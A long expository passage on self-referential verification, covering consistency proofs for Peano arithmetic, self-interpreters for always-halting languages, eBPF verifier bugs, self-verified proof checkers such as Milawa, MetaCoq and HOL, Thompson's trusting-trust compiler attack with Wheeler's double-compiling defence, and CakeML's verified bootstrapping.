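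Artemov's answer to this sort of worry is that the formal proof is only meant to show that the informal argument uses no assumptions beyond Peano arithmetic. Someone who already trusts the theory can therefore establish its consistency without trusting anything more. The 2024 paper accepts that the proof's value depends on how far one already trusts the theory.

Artemov and Grobner both extend the method to all theories in the language of arithmetic that contain Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can list. These include theories that few people would trust, such as Peano arithmetic with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", which has a selector proof of its own consistency even though it also proves its own inconsistency.

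Heck (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, also objected that if proofs of schemes count as proofs, Hilbert would want the enlarged system to prove its own consistency, not just that of Peano arithmetic. Artemov can meet this objection because selector proofs add no new theorems. For any particular n, Peano arithmetic can check the proof the selector returns and derive the nth sentence directly.

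Selector proofs have a clear mathematical use in comparing theories. By Gadsby's result, Peano arithmetic has a selector proof of another theory's consistency exactly when it proves that its own consistency implies the other's. Freund and Pakhomov used this method for Peano arithmetic with slow consistency added. The method cannot work for Peano arithmetic plus Con(PA), as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed in 2019, because that theory would then prove its own consistency sentence. Using a selector that returns proofs about another selector does not help, since Gadsby shows that anything provable with two selectors is already provable with one.

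## Can a programming language run its own interpreter and still always halt?

The gap between proving each instance of a claim and proving it in general has a counterpart in programming. An interpreter is a program that takes another program's code and an input, and returns what that program would return on that input. Python and many other general-purpose languages have interpreters written in themselves. A language in which every program halts cannot have an interpreter written in itself, at least if programs are encoded as numbers or text.

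The standard example of such a language is System T, which Gödel introduced in 1958. It has numbers, functions (including functions that take other functions as inputs), and loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. The textbook chapter *System T of Higher-Order Recursion* shows that System T can still define the Ackermann function, whose value for the inputs 4 and 2 is about 2^65,536. *A Programming Problem* (Harper, 2008) explains that System T computes exactly the functions that Heyting arithmetic (Peano arithmetic without the law of excluded middle) proves total. Even Peano arithmetic does not prove that the function counting the steps in a Goodstein sequence is total, so System T cannot compute it.

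### The diagonal argument

Suppose a language in which every program halts contains its own interpreter u. This means that u(⌜p⌝, x) = p(x) for every program p from numbers to numbers and every number x, where ⌜p⌝ is the code of p.

1. Define d(x) = u(x, x) + 1. This is also a program in the language, so it has a code ⌜d⌝.
2. Run d on its own code: d(⌜d⌝) = u(⌜d⌝, ⌜d⌝) + 1.
3. Since u is an interpreter, u(⌜d⌝, ⌜d⌝) = d(⌜d⌝). So d(⌜d⌝) = d(⌜d⌝) + 1.
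4. Every program halts, so d(⌜d⌝) is a number that equals itself plus 1, which is impossible.

In a general-purpose language only step 4 fails. There, d runs forever on its own code, because the interpreter keeps starting d again.

The argument assumes that all codes belong to one type of data, such as numbers, so that x can be both a program and that program's input. It also assumes that the language can use x twice and add 1 to a result. Ding and Zhang (2024) point out in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* that the argument does not assume a machine can work out a program's code.

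An interpreter for System T always halts and can be written in a general-purpose language. System T therefore leaves out some total computable functions, which the textbook chapter calls an "inescapable trade-off". Heyting arithmetic has a similar limit, because it proves that each System T program halts but does not prove that the interpreter halts. A proof about the interpreter would cover every program at once. Gödel had shown that the consistency of arithmetic follows if every System T program halts, so the second incompleteness theorem also rules out a proof in Heyting arithmetic that they all halt.

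### Budgets and stronger languages

One way around the theorem is to give the interpreter an extra number k and have it stop after at most k steps, whether or not the program has finished. This needs only a loop with k repetitions, so System T can express it. Greg Brown (2024) built such an interpreter in *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*. Even a condensed version takes up 336 kibibytes, and Brown generated it with a shorter program in another language.

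The difficulty is choosing the budget k. Greg Brown shows that no System T program can compute a large enough budget from a program's code. If one could, we could run it first and pass its answer to the interpreter. Together they would form an unlimited interpreter, which a version of the diagonal argument rules out. The definition also requires the interpreter to give the right answer for every large enough budget. Without this condition, one could cheat by using the code of the answer as the "budget".

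The restriction matters little in practice. A fixed budget of 2^65,536 steps is more than any computer could use up, and System T can easily define that number.

Another option is to write the interpreter in a stronger language. System F, which Jean-Yves Girard developed, also lets programs take types as inputs. It computes exactly the functions that a version of second-order arithmetic proves total, and these include the interpreter for System T. Harper posed writing this interpreter as a challenge, and expected it to be hard because the program must implicitly contain a proof that every System T program halts. When programs are coded as numbers, System F cannot interpret itself either, so its interpreter needs a still stronger language, and consistency proofs lead to the same regress.

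### A self-interpreter with typed codes

F-omega extends System F with functions from types to types, and all its programs still halt. Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg presented a self-interpreter for it in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (2016), although conventional wisdom held that a language whose programs all halt could not have one.

When a program of type A has a code of type Exp A, the code of a number has a different type from the code of a function. In the expression u(x, x), x must be both the code of a program and an input that this program accepts. The type checker may therefore reject d, or it may accept d but reject the application of d to its own code. In either case, the proof does not reach its contradiction.

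This only shows that one proof of impossibility fails, so Brown and Palsberg still had to construct an interpreter. They required a program's code to have no steps left to run, and different programs to have different codes. These requirements rule out using the program itself as its code, because it may have steps left to run, and using its final result, because many programs have the same result.

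Érdi (2015) explains the simplest version in slides on the paper. Wherever the program applies a function f to an input a, the code puts a marker m in front:

f a becomes (m f) a.

The code of the whole program is a function that takes m as its argument. Each application f a inside it is written as (m f) a, so nothing can run until m is supplied. The interpreter supplies the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, so (m f) a turns back into f a and the program runs as usual. Brown and Palsberg's main version uses more flexible markers so that other programs can work on the same code, for example to measure a program's size or test whether it has any steps left to run.

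Brown and Palsberg's interpreter is only a self-recogniser, which recovers a program from its code. In Érdi's example, it turns the code "3 + 5" into the program 3 + 5, which then runs and gives 8. A self-evaluator would instead turn the code "3 + 5" into the code "8". *Typed Self-Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions* (Brown and Palsberg, 2017) presents a typed self-evaluator, but for a language that adds recursive types to F-omega. Unrestricted recursive types allow programs that never halt.

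The interpreter also cannot start from ordinary program text, because type checking happens outside F-omega, before the interpreter receives a code. Ding and Zhang consider an interpreter that works more like those for Haskell. It accepts any text and returns either a type error or the code of the result, and all its codes have the same type. If the language can also turn the code of a program and an input into the code of the program applied to that input, the diagonal argument works again. F-omega therefore cannot contain an interpreter of this kind for itself.

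### What counts as an interpreter?

Andrej Bauer (2016) noticed that Brown and Palsberg's conditions are easy to meet. In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, he gives a self-interpreter even for System T, and he says that almost any always-halting language with numbers and pairs has one. He encodes each program as a pair containing its Gödel number and the program itself with all its steps already carried out. The number ensures that different programs have different codes, and the interpreter just returns the other half of the pair.

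Bauer admits that he "abused the definition" and asks for a better one. In his construction, encoding a program already does the interpreter's work. Verkleij (2021) shows in *A Study In Meta* that the same trick produces a self-evaluator. Each program is encoded as a pair containing its original code and the code of its result, and the evaluator just copies the code of the result. An always-halting language can therefore technically have a self-evaluator, but Verkleij concludes that either the definition is faulty or we learn little about a language by knowing that it has one.

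Bauer also proved two limits for System T, which Verkleij extends to other typed languages. First, codes cannot all have the same type. If they did, every function f from a type to itself would have a fixed point, an input that f leaves unchanged. To find it, define N(x) = f(u(x, x)). Then

u(⌜N⌝, ⌜N⌝) = N(⌜N⌝) = f(u(⌜N⌝, ⌜N⌝)),

so u(⌜N⌝, ⌜N⌝) is a fixed point of f. But adding 1 has no fixed point.

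Second, the type of a code must be at least as complex as the type of the program. Numbers have level 0, functions from numbers to numbers have level 1, functions that take those functions as inputs have level 2, and so on. The code of a level-2 program must therefore have at least level 2. Text can be turned into a number, so it has level 0 and cannot serve as the code for any function. This explains why the codes that do work contain so much of the original program.

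It also limits what we can learn from a self-interpreter about its language's reliability. If we read types as statements and programs as proofs, the interpreter takes a code for a proof of A and returns a proof of A. This resembles the reflection principle for every A, which by Löb's theorem no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove. In the simplest version, however, the code becomes a proof of A when applied to the identity function, so the interpreter only unwraps an existing proof, which doesn't tell us which statements have proofs.

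### Restricting programs so that a checker can judge them

The eBPF system in Linux makes this trade by design. It lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for tasks such as filtering network traffic or monitoring the machine. A faulty program there could compromise the whole computer. No checker can decide for every program in a general-purpose language whether it halts, so eBPF allows only restricted programs. Before a program runs, the kernel's verifier checks that it uses memory safely and halts on every input.

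The verifier follows the possible paths through a program and tracks which values each register (a small storage slot in the processor) might hold. It examines only a limited number of instructions in total, so it also works with a step budget. It rejects any program it cannot show to be safe, including some safe ones.

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) give an example in *Keel*. A program writes n bytes into an 800-byte buffer, where n is at most 800, and then writes at most 800 − n bytes after them. The second write can never go past byte 800. But the verifier records only that the second write's starting point and length each lie between 0 and 800. It adds the two maximums and rejects the program as if the write could reach byte 1,600.

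### Who checks the verifier?

The verifier is an ordinary C program, and mistakes in it can let unsafe programs through. *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier* (Yu, 2026) describes an early mistake. A processor can read the same 64 bits as either −8 or a huge positive number, but the verifier kept a single minimum and maximum for both readings. After two comparisons in a program, it recorded that a value was 0 or 1 when it could also be −8. The program could then write outside its memory. Linux 4.14 fixed this in 2017 by tracking the two readings separately.

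Researchers have since proved parts of the verifier correct. A tool called Agni translates the kernel's C code into logical formulas and checks that the ranges the verifier calculates include every value that can occur. Agni has confirmed this for arithmetic and conditional jumps in versions up to Linux 7.1-rc1, and the verifier's developers now run it in their routine testing. Linux 6.18 also adopted a new routine from *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) for multiplying partly known values. But *BeePL* (2025) notes that work on range calculations does not cover the checks for memory safety and termination.

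Even the proved parts had a problem that lasted more than three years. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026) trace it in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*. Suppose a register holds exactly 15, and the program has a branch for values up to 10. The program can never take this branch, but an older version of the verifier still explored it. It lowered the maximum to 10 while its record of the individual bits still gave 15, which produced a range with a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10. It then reset the range to "any value" and continued.

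Agni's proofs did not rule this out because they require only that the verifier never lose a value that can occur. No values can occur on an impossible branch, so any result meets the requirement. The error led the verifier to reject safe programs, though it did not make accepted programs unsafe. In one case, the verifier rejected valid networking programs after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster of computers lost its connections. Vishwanathan and colleagues developed a fast test for such contradictions that lets the verifier skip the impossible branch. Linux has adopted the test's central operation, which the researchers proved correct with Lean and an automated solver.

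Another approach, used by an extension called BCF, is to let users supply a proof when the verifier's ranges are too imprecise. BCF adds a checker of about 5,000 lines of C to the kernel. For the 800-byte buffer, a 33-step proof is enough. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs while formalising this checker. For example, the checker accepted some proof steps without checking them. They also showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs past it.

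Their replacement, Keel, comes with a Lean proof that it accepts a proof only if the safety condition holds. AI tools helped write the Lean proofs, and Lean checked all of them. Keel also limits its time and memory in proportion to the size of its input, and rejects the proof if it exceeds either limit. Exceeding a limit can therefore block a safe program but never let an unsafe one through. Keel's guarantee still depends on the C compiler and on the eBPF verifier, which must state the right safety condition.

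## How can a proof checker be proved correct with its own help?

Lean checked the proofs about Keel, so Keel's guarantee also depends on Lean's proof checker. The same goes for anything verified with a proof assistant, and the builders of several assistants have tried to verify the checker too, usually with the assistant itself or a close relative. Gödel's theorem does not prevent a proof assistant from proving that its checker follows the rules. To prove that the rules are consistent, however, the builders have to settle for a weaker logic or add an assumption.

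### One axiom less or one axiom more

In 2006 Harrison published two theorems about HOL, the higher-order logic of the proof assistant HOL Light. HOL Light checked the proofs of both:

- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with an extra axiom, called I, proves that HOL is consistent.

Both proofs construct a model. Harrison assigns a set to every type in the logic and an element of that set to every term, then shows that each of the ten rules leads from truths to truths. The model needs a universe of sets, U, with room for all the types. HOL has a type of individuals, a type of properties of individuals, a type of properties of those properties, and so on, and each type in this series is larger than the one before. U therefore has to meet two conditions:

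1. U is larger than the set of individuals.
2. If a set is smaller than U, then the set of all its subsets is also smaller than U.

Without the axiom of infinity, one individual is enough, as in Benzmüller and Kirchner's proof, and the natural numbers can serve as U. The sets smaller than U are then the finite sets, so the second condition holds, and HOL can prove all of this.

The axiom of infinity requires infinitely many individuals, so U has to be larger than the set of natural numbers, the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that set, and so on. HOL cannot prove that anything so large exists. If it could, it would prove its own consistency. Harrison therefore adds the existence of such a U as axiom I, and the two proofs are otherwise almost identical. Axiom I is mild by the standards of set theory, because ZF proves it.

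The first theorem covers a logic too weak for most mathematics, but the theorem is still useful for finding bugs. Almost all the implementation bugs in HOL systems had involved renaming variables. Harrison points out that such a bug produces a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so a proof for the weaker logic would expose it.

A bug in HOL Light could also have let a faulty correctness proof through. Harrison considers this unlikely, because the bug would have had to go unnoticed everywhere else and affect this one proof. HOL Light can export its proofs for Isabelle/HOL to check. The two programs have a similar logic but a very different internal structure, so they probably do not share bugs.

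A bigger weakness was that Harrison verified a hand-made model of the kernel rather than its actual OCaml code. The model left out the rules for defining new constants and types, and it imitated some OCaml features that have no direct counterpart in HOL. It also ignored a known flaw in OCaml, which allowed programs to change a piece of text in place, so code outside the kernel could tamper with names the kernel was supposed to protect.

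### Adding definitions

Users of HOL routinely define new constants and types, and a bad rule for definitions can make the logic inconsistent. The faulty rule in early versions of HOL allowed the definition of a constant to mention a type variable that did not appear in the constant's type. One could then define a truth value c as "any two objects of type α are equal", where α stands for any type. The same c is then true when α is a type with one member and false when α is the type of truth values.

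*Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, 2016) extends Harrison's work to cover definitions. It proves that any model of a theory can be extended to a model of the same theory with a new definition added. For example, a user can introduce a new type consisting of the objects with a chosen property, after proving that at least one such object exists. The proof that this rule is safe takes about 400 lines.

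They worked in HOL4, a proof assistant closely related to HOL Light, and added no axioms. Their consistency theorem for full HOL has the form "if there is a model of set theory with an infinite set, then HOL is consistent". Because the assumption is part of the theorem, it cannot affect anything else proved in HOL4. The theorem cannot be proved in HOL4 without the assumption, because HOL4 would then have proved its own logic consistent.

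For HOL without the axiom of infinity, the consistency proof needs only a model of set theory in which every set is finite. The natural numbers provide one if we treat each number as the set of positions where its binary form has a 1, counting from the right and starting at 0. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its members are 0 and 2. The number 0 has no members and is the empty set. HOL4 proves that these sets satisfy all the required axioms, so the consistency theorem for the weaker logic needs no assumption.

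HOL4 also proves, without assuming an infinite set, that whatever HOL derives from some axioms is true in every model of those axioms. Kumar and colleagues call this soundness and compare it to the textbook proof, within set theory, that the rules of first-order logic are sound. This result is weaker than the claim that everything HOL proves is true. It would hold trivially if the axioms had no model, because a derived statement would then have no model to fail in. This is why Gödel's theorem allows HOL4 to prove it.

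Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used this theorem to obtain a reflection principle for HOL. Under a set-theoretic assumption, the principle lets one infer a sentence from the fact that HOL proves it. By Löb's theorem, HOL could not prove every such inference without an assumption.

The kernel verified in the 2016 work was also closer to a real program. Kumar and colleagues wrote it as functions in HOL, following HOL Light's OCaml code closely, and proved that each function respects the rules of the logic. A tool then translated the functions into CakeML, a programming language with a precise mathematical definition, and produced a proof that the CakeML code computes the same results. This kernel later became part of Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

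HOL4 itself remained unverified. Kumar and colleagues reply that people can export the proofs and check them with other programs. They also suggest having the verified kernel check its own correctness proof, though they note that a broken checker might accept a wrong proof about itself.

### Coq in Coq

Coq, renamed Rocq in 2025, has a richer logic than HOL and a much larger kernel, with about 20,000 lines of OCaml and 10,000 lines of C according to *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021). People reported at least one proof of a falsehood every year. These proofs generally exploited programming errors or unexpected interactions between parts of the system. Far fewer exploited errors in the rules of the logic.

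The MetaCoq project, now called MetaRocq, verified a type checker for Coq in Coq itself. In Coq, a statement is a type and a proof is a program of that type, so checking proofs is the same as checking types. Sozeau and his colleagues first wrote a precise specification of the logic, and had to reconstruct some of the rules from Coq's OCaml code. They then proved general facts about the logic, such as that running a program does not change its type and that different orders of computation lead to compatible results. Finally, they wrote a new type checker and proved it correct and complete, meaning that it accepts exactly the programs the specification allows. Sozeau and five colleagues published a full account in the Journal of the ACM in November 2024.

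The proof assumes that every well-typed Coq program halts, a property called normalisation. The checker needs this because types can contain programs. Suppose a function takes a list of length 4 and is given a list of length 2 + 2. The checker has to calculate 2 + 2 to see that the types match. If a type contained a program that ran forever, the checker might run forever too. Coq accepts only functions that halt, so the verified checker could not be defined in Coq without a proof or an assumption that these calculations end.

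Coq cannot prove its own normalisation, the property that every Coq program halts. A falsehood in Coq is a type with no values, and a proof of it would be a program of that type. If every program halts, this program would eventually produce a value. Running a program does not change its type, so the value would belong to a type with no values, which is impossible. Normalisation therefore implies that Coq is consistent. If Coq could prove its own normalisation, it could use this argument to prove its own consistency.

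One can still prove normalisation in a stronger system or for part of the logic. To avoid paradoxes, Coq arranges its types in an infinite series of levels called universes, and any particular proof uses only finitely many of them. Sozeau notes that the best one can hope for is to prove the theory with n universes consistent in the theory with n + 1. *Towards a Scalable Proof Engine* (2023) reports that specialists commonly believe Coq with at most n + 4 universes can prove normalisation for Coq with n. If so, Coq is in the same position as Peano arithmetic, which can only prove its finite parts consistent one at a time. The paper suggests that a verified tool could use this by working for any number of universes and choosing the number each time it runs.

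Another option is to prove a conditional theorem. *Relative normalization* (Dowek and Miquel, 2023) shows how to prove that if a theory U is 1-consistent, then another theory T has the normalisation property. A theory is 1-consistent if it never proves a false claim that a number with some checkable property exists. This condition is a little stronger than consistency. It is natural here because "this program halts" means that a number of steps exists after which the program has finished, and a merely consistent theory could prove this of a program that never halts.

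The specification in Sozeau's 2021 account covers most of Coq's logic but omits a few newer features, such as built-in machine numbers. It also omits the fast evaluation methods Coq can use to compare types. Running the checker requires translating it into OCaml, and the project aims to verify this translation too. MetaCoq includes a verified procedure that strips types and proofs from a program, leaving only the parts that compute. Other verified compilers could then turn the result into machine code.

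Lean4Lean and con-leche are related projects for Lean, whose logic resembles Coq's.

### Milawa: a short checker that approves a longer one

Jared Davis built the theorem prover Milawa for a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. It resembles ACL2, a prover that is used to verify hardware and software and has no small kernel. A small kernel has to check every proof in tiny steps. Davis wanted a prover that could take large steps while still requiring people to trust only a short program.

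The short program, which we call A, is a proof checker written in about 800 lines of the programming language Lisp. It accepts a proof only if every step follows one of the primitive rules of Milawa's logic. Another 900 lines or so handle commands, such as defining a function or adding a theorem to the list of accepted ones.

One of the commands, called "switch", replaces A with a new checker B. Before the kernel carries out the command, it requires a proof of the following statement:

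For every x, if B accepts x as a proof, then A accepts some proof p with the same conclusion.

In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) use the term "fidelity claim" to mean that proof checker B accepts no theorem that checker A could not also accept, though B may accept shorter proofs.

For example, suppose B has a rule that goes from "P or Q" to "Q or P" in one step. A has no such rule, but it has two others:

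- For any P, one may write "not P or P".
- From "P or Q" and "not P or R", one may infer "Q or R".

If we take R to be P, the second rule turns "P or Q" and "not P or P" into "Q or P". A short program can therefore replace each use of B's rule with two steps that A accepts. Davis wrote such a program for every new rule and proved that its output is a well-formed proof, that it has the right conclusion, and that A accepts it. The fidelity claim then follows by induction on the length of B's proofs.

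A can check proofs about B because functions in Milawa's logic are also Lisp programs. Davis could define B in the logic, prove the fidelity claim about that definition, and then have the kernel run it as a program. The kernel creates the logical axiom and the Lisp program from the same text, so the theorem is about the program that runs.

Users also have to prove that each recursive function they define halts. Otherwise, they could define f(x) = f(x) + 1 and derive a contradiction.

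### Why Gödel's theorem is no obstacle

The fidelity claim compares two checkers and does not imply that either one is consistent. If A accepted a proof of 0=1, it would accept a proof of every statement, and the fidelity claim would be true for any B. A can therefore prove the claim without proving its own consistency. In the talk *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, Davis (2009) says that the design avoids the claim "I never lie".

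However, concluding from this proof that B is safe requires trusting A to be more than consistent. The theory T discussed earlier, which adds the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic, is consistent. Since T proves its own inconsistency, it also proves that every sentence has a proof in T. If A used the logic of T and B accepted everything, A could prove the fidelity claim for B, because T proves that each of B's conclusions has a proof in T. The "switch" command would then replace a consistent checker with one that accepts 0=1.

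The fidelity claim is that a proof p exists, and T proves false statements about which proofs exist. To rely on the command, one must believe that the logic of A does not prove false statements of this kind. That belief is reasonable for Milawa, whose logic consists of simple facts about numbers, symbols and pairs, standard rules, and a form of induction, but it has to come from outside A.

### Eleven levels

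Davis hoped to prove the fidelity claim for the whole prover directly in A, but the proof would have been far too large. Davis instead used a series of eleven checkers. A is Level 1 and checks the fidelity claim for Level 2, which then checks the claim for Level 3, and so on. The claim always refers back to A. Level 11 can use all of Milawa's methods for finding proofs, and can treat a whole sequence of them as a single step.

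Level 2 adds 26 simple rules of propositional logic, such as swapping P and Q. Its fidelity proof already involves 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes.

The table shows how much the higher levels help with one moderately difficult theorem about Milawa's method for evaluating expressions. Sizes are in millions of ordered pairs, which Lisp uses to build lists.

| Level | What the level adds | Size of the proof (million pairs) | Time to check it |
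|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primitive rules only | Abandoned after using over 25 gigabytes of memory | – |
| 2 | Basic propositional rules | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 4 | Groundwork for later levels | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 9 | Unconditional rewriting | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | All remaining methods | 27 | Under 3 minutes |

The complete series has 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems, and the proof files take up 8.4 gigabytes. In 2009, Davis checked them on three machines, which took 13.8, 19.8 and 31.2 hours.

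These proofs are too long to write by hand, so Davis first planned them in ACL2 and then had Milawa's own prover find them and write them out in a form that the kernel could check. Myreen and Davis (2011) report in *A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover* that the full prover is about 100,000 lines long. Neither ACL2 nor the prover has to be trusted at this stage, because the kernel would reject any faulty proof that resulted from an error in either. Milawa therefore verifies itself in the sense that its prover finds the proof of its own fidelity, but the kernel, a much smaller program, checks that proof.

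### From Lisp to machine code

In 2009, trust in Milawa still depended on people reading the kernel and on the ordinary Lisp system that ran it. The Lisp system was a large part of what had to be trusted, since the source code of such systems is typically tens of megabytes.

Magnus Myreen had already verified a small Lisp interpreter, but it was too slow for Milawa's proofs and could not use enough memory. Myreen and Davis built a new Lisp system called Jitawa, which translates Lisp functions into machine code as it runs. It has about 8,200 lines of verified machine code, plus a few hundred unverified lines that set up memory and start it. Jitawa completed Milawa's full series of checks in five days, about eight times as long as a leading ordinary Lisp system took.

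Davis and Myreen then used HOL4 to prove three things:

- Milawa's logic is sound.
- The kernel's source code follows this logic.
- Jitawa runs the source code correctly.

Together these give the theorem that, whatever input the kernel receives, it either stops with an error message or prints only statements that are true according to the definition of truth for Milawa's logic. The theorem covers every possible use of the "switch" command, so it also rules out the failure in the example of T.

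HOL4 can prove Milawa's logic sound because HOL is a much stronger logic. Kumar and colleagues needed an extra assumption about infinite sets to prove HOL consistent, but HOL's own axioms are enough to prove Milawa's logic sound. But the final theorem is then proved in HOL4 rather than by Milawa itself.

The theorem allows error messages because a real machine can run out of memory or reach a number too large for it to handle. A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy the theorem. Davis and Myreen showed that the kernel is not such a program by running it through all eleven levels without an error.

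The work uncovered two minor bugs in the kernel. An initial table of functions had an omission, and the kernel accepted some definitions with malformed parameter lists. Davis and Myreen saw no way to use either bug to prove something false. But Davis had written the kernel to be obviously correct, and many careful readers had missed both bugs in the text of the dissertation. This is good evidence that even a short checker benefits from a formal proof.

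Milawa and Jitawa took about four years of one person's work. Users still have to trust HOL4, the operating system, the hardware, the mathematical description of the processor, and the definition of truth for Milawa's logic. HOL4 is not obviously more reliable than Milawa's short kernel, but the two programs are independent, and the proof in HOL4 would probably have revealed a serious mistake in Milawa.

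### Metamath Zero

Mario Carneiro, who proved Lean's logic consistent relative to set theory, designed Metamath Zero to have a very small checker that is verified down to its binary. Metamath Zero uses a simple first-order logic with several kinds of variables, and users state any further axioms they want. A short text file lists the axioms and theorems for people to read, and a separate binary file contains the proofs.

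The proof format is designed for speed. Carneiro reported that the checker could check the main library of Metamath, an older system with a large collection of ZFC proofs, in less than 200 milliseconds. Checking Milawa's proofs about itself took many hours, so a checker this fast would make it far easier to repeat such a check on different machines.

Carneiro plans to prove, in a version of Peano arithmetic within Metamath Zero, that if the binary accepts a file, the listed theorems follow from the listed axioms. This requires describing the processor's instructions in the same logic. Carneiro also designed a programming language whose compiler is meant to produce a proof of correctness along with the machine code, so users do not have to trust the compiler.

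The planned theorem, like Milawa's fidelity claim, is not a statement that the axioms are consistent, so Gödel's theorem does not rule out a proof. Milawa relied on HOL4 for the proof about its machine code, while Metamath Zero is supposed to check the proof about its own machine code itself. In 2022 the fast checker existed, but Carneiro was still working on the proof of its correctness. No completed proof seems to have appeared as of 2026.

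## How does a verified compiler compile itself?

A proof about a program's source code is useful only if the binary, the file of machine code that the processor runs, does what the source specifies. The compiler that produces the binary is itself a binary. Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles and use each version to build the next, so each version depends on all the earlier ones.

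### A fault that leaves no trace in the source

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a prize lecture by one of the creators of Unix, shows how someone could exploit this dependence. It begins with a harmless example. C programmers write \n for a new line. The C compiler's source code in effect defines \n as \n, and the existing compiler binary supplies the actual character code. To add \v for a vertical tab, a developer first writes the character code, 11, into the source and compiles it. After that, the source can define \v as \v. The number 11 is no longer in the source, but each binary passes it on to the next.

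The attack passes on malicious code in the same way:

1. Add code to the compiler's source that recognises the Unix login program and makes it accept an extra password known to the attacker.
2. Add code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the new binary. This uses the same technique as a program that prints its own text.
3. Compile this source, install the resulting binary, and delete both additions from the source.

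The source is now clean, but the binary puts the malicious code into every later version of the compiler that it builds. Thompson concludes that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects against untrusted code. He credits the idea to an Air Force review of the Multics operating system, which Paul Karger and Roger Schell published in 1974. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) reports that Thompson also tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed it.

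Thompson's demonstration shows that such a fault is possible, though not that it is common. Even a perfect proof about a compiler's source therefore doesn't guarantee that the binary is correct. Developers often test a compiler by having it compile its own source, using the result to compile the source again, and checking that the two outputs are identical. A corrupted compiler passes this test because it reproduces its corruption each time.

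### Compiling with a second compiler

Wheeler's defence, which builds on a short 1998 post by Henry Spencer, uses an independent compiler T to check a suspect binary A. In the simplest case, A is supposed to be the result of a compiler compiling its own source code s. The check has three steps:

1. Compile s with T to get a binary B.
2. Compile s again, this time with B, to get a binary C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

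B usually looks quite different from A because T generates different machine code. But if nothing is wrong, A and B are both translations of s, so they behave the same way. Given s as input, they should produce identical output, so C should equal A. If A contains Thompson's malicious code and T does not insert it, B and C will be clean and C will differ from A.

Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to show that if C equals A, then A corresponds to its source. He assumed that T compiles s correctly, though T may be slow or even contain malicious code, as long as this does not affect the result. He also made assumptions about the computers and tools that perform the check. A separate proof shows that C and A will match under normal conditions, which include a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input.

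Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate Thompson-style fault, which the comparison exposed. The largest was GCC, a widely used C compiler, with Intel's compiler as T. The files did not match at first. After a long search, Wheeler found that GCC's build process reused a library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, so the binary mixed the output of two compilers. With the build process corrected, the files were identical.

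A match shows that the binary corresponds to the source, but not that the source is correct or harmless. Any error in s will be in both A and C. The method also fails if someone has corrupted T and A in the same way. Wheeler suggests using a formally verified compiler as T, since T need not be fast enough for everyday work.

### Compiling inside the logic

CompCert, a C compiler verified in Coq, shows why verifying the source is not enough. A systematic search for compiler bugs found none in CompCert's verified part but found some in every other compiler tested. However, *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) points out that Coq translates CompCert into OCaml and that an ordinary OCaml compiler then produces the binary. A fault in the OCaml compiler could therefore introduce a fault into the CompCert binary.

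The developers of CakeML avoided this step by having a proof assistant carry out the compilation as part of a proof. Kumar, Myreen and colleagues reported the first bootstrapping of a formally verified compiler in *CakeML* (2014). Kumar (2016), in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, calls the technique "proof-grounded bootstrapping". All the proofs are in HOL4, and the current version works as follows:

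1. The developers write the compiler as a mathematical function, compile, in higher-order logic. It takes a program and returns a list of bytes.
2. They prove that, for every program p that passes the type checker, the machine code compile(p) behaves as p prescribes.
3. A tool translates the definition of compile into a CakeML program P, and proves that P computes the function compile.
4. HOL4 works out the value of compile(P). The result is a theorem of the form compile(P) = M, where M is a particular list of bytes.

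By step 2, M behaves as P prescribes, and by step 3, P computes compile. M is therefore machine code that implements the compiler.

The small compiler for sums described earlier can illustrate step 4. Its definition says that compile(2 + 3) consists of compile(2), compile(3) and the instruction "add". The definition also says that compile(2) is "push 2" and compile(3) is "push 3". A proof assistant can substitute these values one at a time, checking each substitution as a logical inference, and arrive at the theorem

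compile(2 + 3) = push 2, push 3, add.

HOL4 does the same for P, except that P is an entire compiler.

This is not circular, because M plays no part in the proof that M is correct. No existing compiler translates P, so a corrupted compiler cannot directly insert anything into M. A compiler fault could still affect M indirectly, because HOL4 is a Standard ML program and an ordinary compiler produced its binary. But that fault would have to make HOL4 accept a false theorem about M.

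### From mathematical function to working program

The proof in step 2 is long because CakeML is a realistic language, with modules, exceptions and data that programs can change. The 2019 compiler passed each program through 12 intermediate languages. The early stages removed features such as modules, and the later ones arranged data in memory and assigned values to the processor's registers. The developers proved that each stage preserved the program's behaviour, apart from possible memory errors.

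The proof also has to cover CakeML programs that run forever. The definition of a program's behaviour uses a step budget, like the interpreters for System T. A program halts if it finishes within some budget, and runs forever if it runs out of steps under every budget. Higher-order logic can express this distinction even though no program can decide it in general. In the 2014 system, one function described a complete interactive session, including whether it would run forever. No program can compute this function, so the developers translated only the part that reads and compiles the next command.

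A mathematical function also cannot read a file or print anything, so the developers wrote a short CakeML program that reads the input, passes it to the translated compiler and prints the result. They proved this program correct separately.

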